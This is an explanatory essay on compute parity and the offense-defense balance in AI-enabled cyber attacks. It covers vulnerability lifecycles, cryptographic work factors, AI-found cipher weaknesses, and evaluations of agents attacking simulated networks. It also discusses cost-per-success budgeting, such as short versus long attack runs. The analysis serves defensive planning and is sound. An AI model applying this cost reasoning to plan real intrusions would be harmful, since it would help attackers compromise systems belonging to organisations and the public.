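# Compute Parity and the Offense-Defense Balance in AI-Enabled Cyber Conflict

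## What compute parity and the offense-defense balance mean

Compute parity means that an attacker and a defender use equal amounts of compute in the same contest over a computer system. Compute here means the processing that an AI system uses, mostly to run a model rather than to train it. The offense-defense balance, an older idea from the study of war, is how much an attacker must spend to succeed relative to what the defender spends to prevent it.

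The two ideas are now linked because AI systems do work for both attackers and defenders that until recently only trained people could do. They search software for flaws, develop ways to exploit them, and write fixes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses by AI companies indicating that malicious actors and state-linked groups already use AI tools in real attacks. AI providers charge by use, so each of these tasks has a price. Anyone responsible for the security of a company, a shared software project or a country can therefore ask whether matching the attackers' spending would be enough to protect it.

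### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that an attacker could use. It usually goes through five stages. A programmer creates it, nearly always by mistake. Someone discovers it. That person or another builds an exploit, a working way to use the flaw to gain access or control. The software's maintainers write a patch, a change that removes the flaw. Finally, the people who run the software install the patch on each machine, which stays exposed until they do. The exploit can come before or after the patch, and the order matters.

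The flaw nicknamed "Copy Fail" was in the kernel, or core, of Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. According to the University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape*, the flaw dates to 2017 and let anyone with an ordinary account on an affected machine take full control of it. More than eight years passed before the security researcher Taeyang Lee had an idea about where a neglected kind of flaw might lie. An AI tool then searched the whole cryptographic part of the kernel in roughly an hour, according to Xint, the tool's maker. That hour doesn't include the human research that told Lee where to point the tool.

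The Linux security team received the report on March 23, 2026, and a fix entered the kernel's source code on April 1 (UCLA, 2026). Xint held back its announcement for about a month, until April 29, so that Linux distributors could prepare their own versions of the patch. A working exploit was public within 24 hours of the announcement, and on April 30 UCLA was passing on reports of attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added Copy Fail to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities on May 1, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Linux Root Access Bug CVE-2026-31431 to KEV* (2026).

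Each side can spend compute at most of these stages, though not on the same work.

| Stage | What an attacker's compute can do | What a defender's compute can do |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Very little, since the mistake is somebody else's | Check new code before release |
| Discovery | Search the released software | Search the same software, with full access to its design and source code |
| Exploit | Turn the flaw into working access | Confirm that a reported flaw is real and serious |
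| Patch | Compare the old and new versions to learn what changed | Write and test the repair |
| Installation | Look for machines without the patch | Find those machines first and test the patch on them |

Attackers and defenders do nearly the same work when searching for vulnerabilities, so comparisons of token budgets fit the discovery stage best. Their work differs more at the other stages. Even the creation of a vulnerability can take more than one step. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake that entered FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, in 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganized the code around it. A defender who checks only newly written lines could miss such a flaw.

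Attackers can also wait for a patch and work backward from it to an exploit. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave models from the AI company Anthropic 21 published patches for the Windows kernel. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations, built eight complete exploits for $15,700 in usage charges, or about $2,000 each. The exploits took hours, while Microsoft's automatic update service typically needs seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11. The $2,000 doesn't cover the rest of an actual attack, which would also need targets, a way to reach them and a way to avoid detection. Still, extra compute can help defenders write a patch faster but does little to shorten a week of cautious rollout.

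### Tokens, agents and the price of running them

A language model reads and writes text in short pieces called tokens, often a word or part of a word. Producing each token takes a round of arithmetic on specialized chips, so work that uses more tokens costs more. Companies that sell access to models usually bill by the token.

An AI agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. In the set-up that Carlini and colleagues used, the agent reads a program's source code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to check, and repeats this until it reports a flaw or gives up. Each round uses more tokens, which adds to the cost. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) reports that one attempt at a long simulated attack on a corporate network, with a budget of 100 million tokens, costs $12,500, or $125 per million tokens.

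More compute can help by letting a model work longer on one attempt or make more attempts. Bengio and colleagues report that giving models more computing power for intermediate steps has led to particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. To make use of repeated attempts, Anthropic's researchers ran their agent about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and turned up a flaw in code from 1998, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have identified it beforehand, so the cost of finding the flaw includes the other runs in the search.

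On top of the token bill, Anthropic paid security contractors to check reports by hand before sending them to the software's maintainers. An attacker has less need for such checks, because a false lead wastes only the attacker's own time.

### The balance as a cost ratio

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) traces the offense-defense balance to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who proposed it in 1978 as a way to judge how likely states are to fight. One way to assess the balance is to ask whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each additional dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. If less is enough, states can protect themselves without an arms race. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) expresses the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an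 attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

For a computer system, the same ratio is

balance = A / D

where A is the least an attacker must spend to succeed and D is what the defender spends to prevent it. If a company spends $100,000 on protecting a system and the cheapest successful attack costs $300,000, the balance is 3 and favors the defender. If the cheapest successful attack costs $20,000, the balance is 0.2 and favors the attacker. Success is never certain, so A needs a stated chance of success behind it, say one in two.

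At parity, both sides spend the same amount, so the attacker has exactly D to spend. That is too little only if A is larger than D, so parity protects the defender exactly when the balance is above 1.

Even when the ratio is above 1, an extra dollar of defense can cost the attacker less than a dollar. Suppose a defender has spent $1 million and an attacker would need to spend $3 million. Another $100,000 of defense might force the attacker to spend only $50,000 more. The defender would still be well protected, but the added defense would cost it more than it cost the attacker. The balance can also shift as budgets grow. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, by Garfinkel and Dafoe, presents simple models in which rising investment favors the attacker at first and the defender later.

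In land warfare, the rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's forces. In cyberspace, many officials and scholars believe the attacker has the advantage. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, disputes both that belief and the idea that cyberspace as a whole has a single balance. Slayton argues that a balance exists only between particular adversaries, with their own skills and technologies. Rather than comparing costs alone, Slayton compares the value of an attack less its cost with the value of the defense less its cost.

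Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. In a companion policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Slayton estimates that the operation probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran and delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. The main expense was intelligence about the physical plant, much of which was not stored on any computer. Breaking into an office network doesn't require such intelligence, so the balance for Stuxnet is weak evidence about the balance for ordinary data theft.

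The objection holds up well with AI agents, though one of its premises has weakened. Skilled labor dominated the costs on both sides of Stuxnet, and both sides can now buy some of that skill as AI tokens. But the number of tokens an attack needs still depends on its target. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a UK government finding that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. An exploit for a flaw patched a month ago could be useless against a business that follows such a policy and sufficient against one that does not, at the same price to the attacker. A company can work with a balance that is specific to each pair of attacker and defender, because it knows its own side and can estimate the other. A country contains a very large number of these pairs, and an average over them may not describe any of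 them.

The ratio is hard to use in practice for two reasons. First, estimates of what offensive operations cost have differed by a factor of a million, according to Lohn, so any figure for A needs a description of the operation it covers. Second, Lohn points out that the defender and the target are often different organizations. With Copy Fail, a security firm paid for the search, kernel developers wrote the repair, distributors packaged it, and universities and many others installed it. D is spread across all of them, and no single organization sees the total.

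### Four readings of parity

"Equal compute" can mean equal tokens, spending, processing or model quality. A defender can have parity in one of these and be far behind in another.

Tokens are the easiest to count, but they are not a standard unit of work. Models differ in how much arithmetic they do per token, how much each token costs, and how much it accomplishes. Measuring in dollars accounts for price, but equal spending can still buy very different amounts of searching. At $125 per million tokens, $12,500 buys the 100 million tokens in Breunig's example, while an attacker with a model at a fifth of that price gets 500 million for the same money. An attacker could also use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. On hardware the attacker already owns, the extra cost is mainly electricity, and on stolen computing capacity it may be close to nothing.

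Processing means the arithmetic that the chips perform. It grows with the number of tokens and, roughly, with the number of parameters the model uses for each token. This definition is hard to use for a company that buys access to a model and never sees the chips. It suits governments better, since they can count data centers and restrict chip sales.

Equal model quality differs from the other conditions because it concerns which model the compute runs. Xiao and colleagues tested six models on security patches for the Firefox browser, with the same limit of three million tokens for every trial. Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for eight of the 18 patched flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 for two, two other models for one each, and the remaining two for none. The models did not all get the same number of trials at this stage, because each could attempt exploits only for flaws it had already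 triggered, and the tests ran against the browser's JavaScript engine alone, not the full browser. Neither caveat comes close to explaining the difference between eight exploits and none. Ten times as many tokens might not have closed the gap for a model that produced no exploits, and a defender who matches an attacker's token count with a much weaker model has only nominal parity.

Dollars are the natural unit for someone setting a budget, as long as the comparison also specifies each side's model. Tokens work well when both sides use the same model, as in many trials.

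### Three meanings of "ahead"

The word "ahead" is just as loose. A defender might mean fewer break-ins, smaller losses, or attackers who find the attempt not worth its cost. A little notation keeps these apart. Let n be the number of attempts in a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, L the defender's loss from each success, V the attacker's gain from it, and c the attacker's cost per attempt. Then:

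- expected break-ins = n × p
- expected losses = n × p × L
- an attempt is not worth its cost when p × V is less than c

Searching for vulnerabilities mostly lowers p. Good backups and separated networks lower L even if p does not change, so a hospital with twice as many break-ins as last year can still have smaller losses. Stuxnet shows another way the meanings can differ. The attackers got in, and Slayton estimates that Iran's loss was modest, but the operation was still worth its cost to the attackers because they valued the goal highly.

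A fall in the price of compute affects the attacker's calculation most. An attempt with a 3% chance of yielding $50,000 has an expected return of $1,500, so a rational criminal would not make it at a cost of $2,000. At a cost of $1,000, the same attempt is profitable, even though the defender is no weaker. Murphy and Stone argue that many poorly defended companies have escaped attack partly because attacking them was unprofitable, and partly because skilled attackers were scarce and faced the threat of prison. They argue that AI is removing this protection. Their argument does not apply to every attacker. A state that wants one particular secret may have a V so large that no realistic cost deters it, and defenders can then change only p and L.

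The claim to test is that a defender who matches or exceeds attackers on compute stays ahead of them. Breunig makes a version of this claim about tokens, comparing security to the proof-of-work contests behind cryptocurrencies. Whether the claim is true may well depend on which of the four readings of parity and which of the three meanings of "ahead" we use, and on who the attacker and defender are.

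The test begins with what kind of cost advantage a defender can have and whether attack costs can outgrow defense costs. It then covers how much compute an attack takes and how to correct that figure for better models and earlier access to them. The next steps are the chance that the defender finds a vulnerability first, the combined effect of many points of entry, and the work of repair. Search and repair together give an estimate of the balance, which trials and real attacks can confirm or contradict.

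## Work factor: whether attack costs outgrow defense costs

The ratio A / D describes the balance at one level of spending. A defender deciding whether to spend more also needs to know how the attacker's cost, A, changes as the defender's spending, D, grows. If a small rise in D multiplies A by a billion, the attacker's budget hardly matters. If doubling D only doubles A, a defender facing a richer opponent has to keep matching that opponent's spending. Cryptography, the design and breaking of codes, offers the clearest examples of both, because cryptographers can often calculate the cost of an attack in advance.

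### What a work factor measures

The work factor of a protection is the effort that the best known attack needs to defeat it. Claude Shannon described this idea in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), calling it the "work characteristic". He proved that perfect secrecy requires a secret key at least as long as the message. Ordinary ciphers use far shorter keys, so a long enough intercepted message nearly always contains enough information to identify the key, and only the work of finding the key protects the sender. Shannon proposed measuring that work as the average effort, for example in hours, needed to find the key from a given length of intercepted text.

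Shannon also saw that any such figure could be wrong, because a cipher may resist every method people have tried and still fall quickly to one nobody has thought of. One remedy was to design the cipher so that breaking it would require solving a problem already known to be laborious. Much of the cryptography on the internet relies on this approach, which is secure only if the problem is as hard as people believe.

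Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), applied the idea to computer security in general. They advised comparing the cost of getting around a protection with what a likely attacker can spend. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. An attacker typing one guess every five seconds would need nearly a month to try them all, while a computer testing a million a second would need less than half a second. Whether the password is good enough therefore depends on who is attacking.

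### Exponential, quadratic and linear costs

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, a string of bits (ones and zeros). An attacker without the key can try every possible key, and each added bit doubles the number of possibilities. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, had 56-bit keys, or about 72 quadrillion possibilities. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. It found a DES key in 56 hours, after trying roughly a quarter of the possible keys. On average, the machine would have to try half the keys, which would take a little under five days.

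At the same speed, an average search for a 128-bit key would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ years, or about four billion times the age of the universe. A trillion such machines, at a cost of $250 quadrillion, would still take 60 million years. Faster chips don't help much, since a millionfold gain in speed offsets only about 20 bits of key length.

A longer encryption key adds little work for the defender. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key, so the longer key takes about 40% more computing but multiplies the attacker's search by 2¹²⁸. Compute parity is therefore irrelevant here. An attacker with a billion times the defender's compute gains about 30 bits, and a key 30 bits longer cancels that gain.

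The attacker's work grows more slowly in a scheme that Ralph Merkle devised as a student in 1974 and published in 1978. It allows two people who have never met to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper hears everything they send. The sender makes n puzzles, each an encrypted message weak enough that anyone can solve it in about n steps. Every puzzle contains a serial number and a different secret key. The receiver picks one at random, solves it, and announces the serial number. The sender looks up that number to find the key they now share. The eavesdropper hears the number too, but can't tell which puzzle it came from, and so has to solve half of them on average.

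With n at one million, the sender and receiver do about a million steps each, and the eavesdropper needs about half a trillion, or 250,000 times their combined work. This protects them against an eavesdropper at parity, who could solve only two of the million puzzles with two million steps, but not against one with a million times their compute, who could solve them all. Raising n to a billion would restore the margin, but the sender would have to transmit a billion puzzles, or 32 gigabytes at 32 bytes each. Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody proved in 2009 that no key exchange built only from this kind of generic scrambling can make the eavesdropper's work grow faster than the square of the sender's and receiver's work.

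Proof of work, the mechanism behind Bitcoin, gives the defender no such advantage. Computers called miners add blocks of payments to a shared record by hashing, which turns data into a short number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. A block counts only if its hash is below a target, and the only known way to find such a hash is trial and error. When two versions of the record compete, participants accept the one that took more work to produce. An attacker who wants to reverse a payment must therefore produce a rival version faster than all the honest miners together.

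Satoshi Nakamoto's 2008 paper introducing Bitcoin gives the chance that an attacker who is z blocks behind will ever catch up. If the attacker has a share q of all the computing power, and q is below one half, that chance is (q / (1 − q))ᶻ. An attacker six blocks behind has a 0.6% chance with 30% of the power and a 30% chance with 45%. The protection fails once the attacker reaches parity in hashing power, because at 50% the attacker is certain to catch up eventually.

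The economist Eric Budish worked out what this costs in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018). Miners compete until their spending on each block roughly equals the reward for it. To deter an attack, the cost of outpacing them for as long as the attack lasts has to exceed what the attacker would gain:

spending per block × length of the attack in blocks > value of the attack

Bitcoin's security grows only in proportion to what its miners spend. Suppose they spend $200,000 per block and an attack lasts six blocks, or about an hour. Outpacing them costs a little over $1.2 million. Deterring an attack worth $1 billion would take about $167 million per block, or $8.8 trillion a year, because miners have to spend it every ten minutes whether or not anyone attacks. The true cost to the attacker could be lower, since a successful attacker also collects block rewards. It could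 also be much higher if the attack ruined confidence in Bitcoin and made the attacker's specialized mining machines worthless. Budish argues that Bitcoin depends on this added cost.

The growth rates differ most when an attacker's compute rises sharply. The table shows the defender's response to a sudden thousandfold increase.

| Protection | How the attacker's cost grows | What restores the old margin | Does parity matter? |
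|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher key | Doubles with each added bit | 10 more key bits | No |
| Merkle's puzzles | With the square of the honest work | 32 times as much work | Parity is safe, but a far richer attacker can win |
| Proof of work | In proportion to the honest work | 1,000 times as much work | Yes, the protection fails at parity |

### The dispute over tokens and proof of work

Most break-ins don't involve guessing a key. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that nobody can calculate a work factor directly for many protections, because no systematic attack on them is possible. Attackers get past them indirectly, by waiting for hardware to fail or searching for a mistake in the implementation, and how long that takes is very hard to estimate reliably. A 128-bit key is no help if the program leaks it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos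 Preview had found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, all due to programmers' errors that an attacker could have exploited without breaking the underlying mathematics, which was sound.

AI agents now let anyone buy much of this search by the token. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (April 2026), Breunig concluded that a defender hardens a system by spending more tokens discovering exploits than attackers will spend using them. The evidence came from a UK AI Security Institute test in which models attacked a simulated corporate network. The attack had 32 steps, and the institute estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the only model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. The models were still making progress at 100 million tokens, the most the institute allowed.

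If more tokens keep producing more exploits, the side that stops buying tokens first loses. Breunig adds that the market value of an exploit determines how much the defender has to spend, since attackers have no reason to spend more on an exploit than it is worth. This is close to Budish's condition for Bitcoin.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, replied that the comparison is wrong. A search for a hash with a given property is certain to succeed if it runs long enough, so the side with more computing power eventually wins. But a model examining a piece of code can take only so many meaningfully different paths. Once repeated runs have covered them, further runs add nothing, because the limit is then the model's intelligence. On this view, better models and faster access to them will decide the contest.

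As an example, antirez gives the 1998 OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic's agent found. Recognizing it requires understanding how several defects, at least one of them harmless alone, combine into something dangerous. When antirez tried weaker models on the code, they sometimes named one of the defects but did not grasp the combination. Somewhat stronger models were less likely to report any problem, because they invented fewer problems. The trial was informal and covered only one flaw, and antirez does not report the number of runs. The comparison of six models by Xiao and colleagues, in which some produced no exploits, is consistent with antirez's results.

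A little arithmetic shows where the two positions part. Suppose a single run of a model has a chance p of finding a particular flaw, and that runs are independent. After M runs, the chance that at least one has found it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

For a hash search, p is tiny but the same for everyone and never zero, so success becomes nearly certain as M grows. For a model searching software, p differs from flaw to flaw. In a program with ten flaws, for example, a model might find each of two flaws in 10% of runs, each of three others in 1% of runs, and the remaining five never. Ten runs would then find 1.6 flaws on average, and a hundred would find 3.9. A thousand runs would almost always find all five flaws the model can find, so increasing to ten thousand would add almost nothing.

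Breunig is right about the steep part of that curve, and antirez is right about the flat part. The claim that a weak model would fail even with infinite tokens is too strong if taken literally, because a model that picks its words at random gives some probability to nearly any text, including a correct account of the flaw. But if that probability is one in a trillion, no real budget would cover enough attempts, so the weak model would still fail in practice.

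The OpenBSD case partly supports each of them. If the true rate for Mythos Preview was one run in a thousand, then Anthropic's thousand or so runs had a 63% chance of finding the flaw, and three thousand would have had a 95% chance. One discovery is weak evidence for a rate, but it suggests that the number of runs mattered a great deal for a model capable of finding the flaw, though apparently not for the weaker models that antirez tried.

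The institute's test can't settle the question because its simulated network had a way through, while a hardened program may have no flaw that a given model can find. Progress along a known 32-step route reveals little about when a search of such a program would stop finding flaws. Measurements of how success rises with tokens belong in the estimate of attack costs.

Anthropic's work on AES offers a longer record of a single search and complicates antirez's argument. Anthropic aimed to improve on the best published attack against a weakened version of the cipher. At first Mythos Preview found nothing and reported that nothing easy was left to find in the most-studied cipher of its type, which an observer could have taken for saturation. A researcher then wrote that the models were giving up because they thought the task impossible, and the model rewrote its own instructions to require new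 ideas. The central idea came after three more days and several hundred million tokens. According to Anthropic, the finished attack took a billion output tokens in all.

So a search can level off because of its instructions while the model is still capable of more. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in another of Anthropic's searches, where two copies of the model explored the same attack idea and one dismissed it as infeasible before the other made it work. A single run could well have stopped there. On the other hand, Anthropic says that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers, so one of those models would probably have made no progress with a billion tokens.

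If both sides have the same model, saturation helps the defender. In the imaginary program, once the defender has made a thousand runs and fixed the five flaws the model can find, an attacker with that model will find nothing, even in a hundred thousand runs. The defender needs only enough runs to reach the flat part of the curve, not as many as the attacker. But if the attacker has a better model that finds one of the other five flaws in 1% of runs, the attacker has a 63% chance of success within a hundred runs, a tenth as many as the defender made.

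Software defenders also have the advantage that a repaired flaw stays repaired as long as nobody changes the code around it, whereas Bitcoin miners must pay for their security again with every block. Breunig points out that companies relying on the same open-source library can share the cost of securing it, although a widely used library is also worth more to attackers. Some programming languages and proof methods remove whole classes of flaws, so attackers cannot find them however many tokens they use. Breunig's rule is a reasonable guide for new or fast-changing code that nobody has searched thoroughly, provided that both sides have similar models, but it overstates what a defender must keep spending on stable code.

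### AI cryptanalysis and the ciphers in use

A long key protects only against known attacks. A shortcut reduces the work an attack takes at every key length, and looking for one is open-ended, much like looking for flaws in software. AI systems began to find such shortcuts in 2026. By December, these shortcuts had lowered the work factor of some cryptography in everyday use, according to the companies that discovered them and the US government. Neither the companies nor the government has officially named the algorithm or published how much work an attack now takes.

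In results Anthropic published in July, Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way to prove who sent a message). HAWK was a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for algorithms that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. None of the July results affected systems in use.

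The computation needed to attack HAWK still grows exponentially with its key size, and Anthropic says that doubling the key length would restore the intended security. But longer keys would also remove much of the reason for choosing HAWK, which was its compactness. Defenders can usually restore lost bits of security, but sometimes only through changes that make the product no longer worth using.

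The attack on AES was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, a gain of eight to ten bits. It works only against seven of the cipher's ten rounds, and it assumes that the attacker can have 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted under the secret key, far more than is practical. The work factor of full AES did not change. The work factor of full LEA, a cipher for small devices, did not change either, but the model's attack on 13 of its 24 rounds runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, while the best earlier attack needed 2⁸⁶ operations. Anthropic also reports gains of less than tenfold, or about three bits, in attacks on Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1, but does not specify whether these apply to the full algorithms.

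These attacks took longer to check than to find. The model found the improved attack on AES in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to confirm because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key.

On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's new standards for resisting quantum computers. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack them. According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), a panel of cryptographers estimated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations and found no new attack by conventional computers. Trying every possible 256-bit key would take vastly fewer operations, so the result did not lower the standards' work factor. The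 other three papers support the security of lattice-based systems.

Two days later the US National Security Agency (2026) announced that leading AI companies had disclosed more serious discoveries, which "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use." It urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum algorithms. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each company, during tests of unreleased models, had discovered that part of the cryptography used on the internet is weaker than people believed. The problem lies in the mathematics itself, not in programmers' errors. The companies say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat.

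Most of the public evidence points to elliptic curve cryptography with 256-bit keys, which secures a large share of web connections, messaging apps and cryptocurrency wallets. Valsorda (2026) noted in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the NSA told operators to look for every elliptic curve system except those with the larger P-384 and P-521 curves. The NSA did not list RSA, the other widely used public-key method. Hurst (2026) objected in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA, so the agency would have made the same choices with or without a new attack.

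Hurst's objection is a good one for the advisory, but the case no longer depends on the advisory alone. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, the most common of these curves, was "broken". He stresses that cryptographers use the word for any algorithm weaker than they expected, even one that no attacker could defeat in practice. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*, writes that the New York Times reported on December 7 that the weakness affects a weaker version of elliptic curve cryptography. Anthropic reportedly knew of it by October, and OpenAI reproduced it in November.

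How far the work factor fell is still a matter of rumor. Elliptic curve keys have always needed to be longer than AES keys for the same security, because the number of steps in the best known attack is about the square root of the number of possible keys. A 256-bit key therefore provided 128 bits of security. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, relays speculation that a new algorithm reduces this to a third of the key length, or about 85 bits, which would cut the attacker's work by a factor of several trillion. Cook roughly estimates that breaking a key would then cost between $10 million and $1 billion, with about $100 million as a middle figure.

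Even if the rumor is true, the work of an attack still grows exponentially with key length, and a 384-bit key would restore the full 128 bits of security. Each operation would take the defender roughly three times as much computing, since the arithmetic grows with about the cube of the key length. The balance of costs would also still heavily favor the defender. Setting up one protected connection costs far less than a cent, so a $100 million attack would cost more than ten billion times as much. But a state could afford that for a sufficiently valuable key. When defense costs this little, a key is safe only if attacking it costs more than any interested attacker could pay, however high the ratio of attack to defense costs.

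The price per key also depends on details that nobody has published. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions to the news, including a question from the blog int08h about whether an attacker could do most of the computation once, store the results in a large table, and reuse them against many keys. If so, the first key might cost $100 million and later ones might be cheap. Tsai also quotes the security writer Marin Ivezic, whose sources said the lab expected to need at least six months to demonstrate the attack.

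A defender can't repair this kind of weakness completely, because an attacker may already have copies of the encrypted data. The NSA says adversaries are collecting such data now to decrypt when they can. Longer keys or new algorithms protect only what people send after the change, so the work factor has to stay high enough to prevent decryption for as long as the secret matters.

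## Estimating what an attack costs in compute

Researchers have to measure what it costs to break into an office network because nobody can calculate it in advance. They let AI agents attack test systems many times, record how often the agents succeed and how many tokens they use, and price the tokens. This gives an estimate of A, the attacker's side of the balance, that covers little besides compute.

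### How success rises with the token budget

In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security firm Irregular reported on tests in which agents could use far more compute than testers usually allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how each organization ran some of its private hacking tests on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 rounds of the agent's loop. Both condensed the earlier parts of a run so that the agent could continue after reaching the limit on how much text the model can process at once.

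In AISI's tests, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones. The samples were large enough to show this trend but too small to estimate any model's success rate precisely.

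*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) drew on AISI results for ten models and 71 tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. The testers told the agents when they had solved a task. An attacker usually gets the same signal, because an exploit gives access only if it works.

Extra tokens may help less with some kinds of defense than with attack. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with BOTS v1, a set of attack investigation exercises. Success on Cybench rose with spending, but more expensive runs on BOTS v1 did not reliably score higher. Two benchmarks are weak evidence, and investigation is only part of a defender's work. Defenders and attackers search for vulnerabilities in similar ways, so a larger budget should help both about equally with that task.

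### One long run or many short ones

A success rate alone doesn't show which budget an attacker should choose. Irregular proposed a measure that does:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

If every run uses its whole budget, the expected cost per success equals the budget divided by the success rate. On difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that cost per success falls at first as the budget grows and then rises. Very short runs use few tokens each but almost never succeed, so the failures add up. Very long runs spend many of their tokens after the agent has made a fatal mistake or started on an approach that won't work.

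AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The table extends this example to other token budgets, assuming that each doubling adds 5.4 percentage points to the success rate.

| Tokens per run | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | 54 million |
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 3 million | 8.1% | 37 million |
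| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

The long runs succeed six times as often as the 2-million-token runs but use about four times as many tokens per success. The true difference in tokens per success would be somewhat smaller, since a run that succeeds early stops using tokens. An attacker who looked only at this table would still make many runs of about 3 million tokens, even though more than nine in ten would fail.

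That could be a serious mistake, because an average success rate of 5% over many tasks is consistent with two very different situations. Twenty-five short runs use the same 50 million tokens as one long run. If each short run has an independent 5% chance against the target, at least one will succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the long run. But the model might instead solve 5% of targets on every short run and the other 95% on none. Then 25 short runs are no better than one, and the long run is six times as likely to succeed.

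Some tasks clearly belong to the second case. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports that no model completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack that Breunig wrote about, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A thousand runs of 2 million tokens would use 2 billion tokens and very probably all fail. The average number of tokens per success is infinite for short runs on such a task, however low it is on other tasks.

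Network attacks are especially likely to need long runs, since each step depends on access the agent gained earlier. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among parallel runs helped least on tasks where the environment changes as the agent acts. Their finding also qualifies antirez's view that repeated runs of a model eventually stop finding anything new, because a longer run of the same model could still make progress after short runs have reached that point. A defender who wants to know how much compute an attack needs therefore has to test at several budgets, including some large enough that the success rate has stopped rising.

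### Complete attacks on a simulated network

"The Last Ones" has four subnets and about 20 machines. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack. It averaged 22 steps over its ten attempts, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack within weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had twice as many successes as the earlier one. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the attack, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with its US counterpart. The open-weight Kimi K3 had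 done so once in ten attempts.

| Results published in 2026 | Model | Completed attacks | Most tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 333 million |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 500 million |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 167 million |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 333 million |
| July | Best closed models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 167 million and 143 million |

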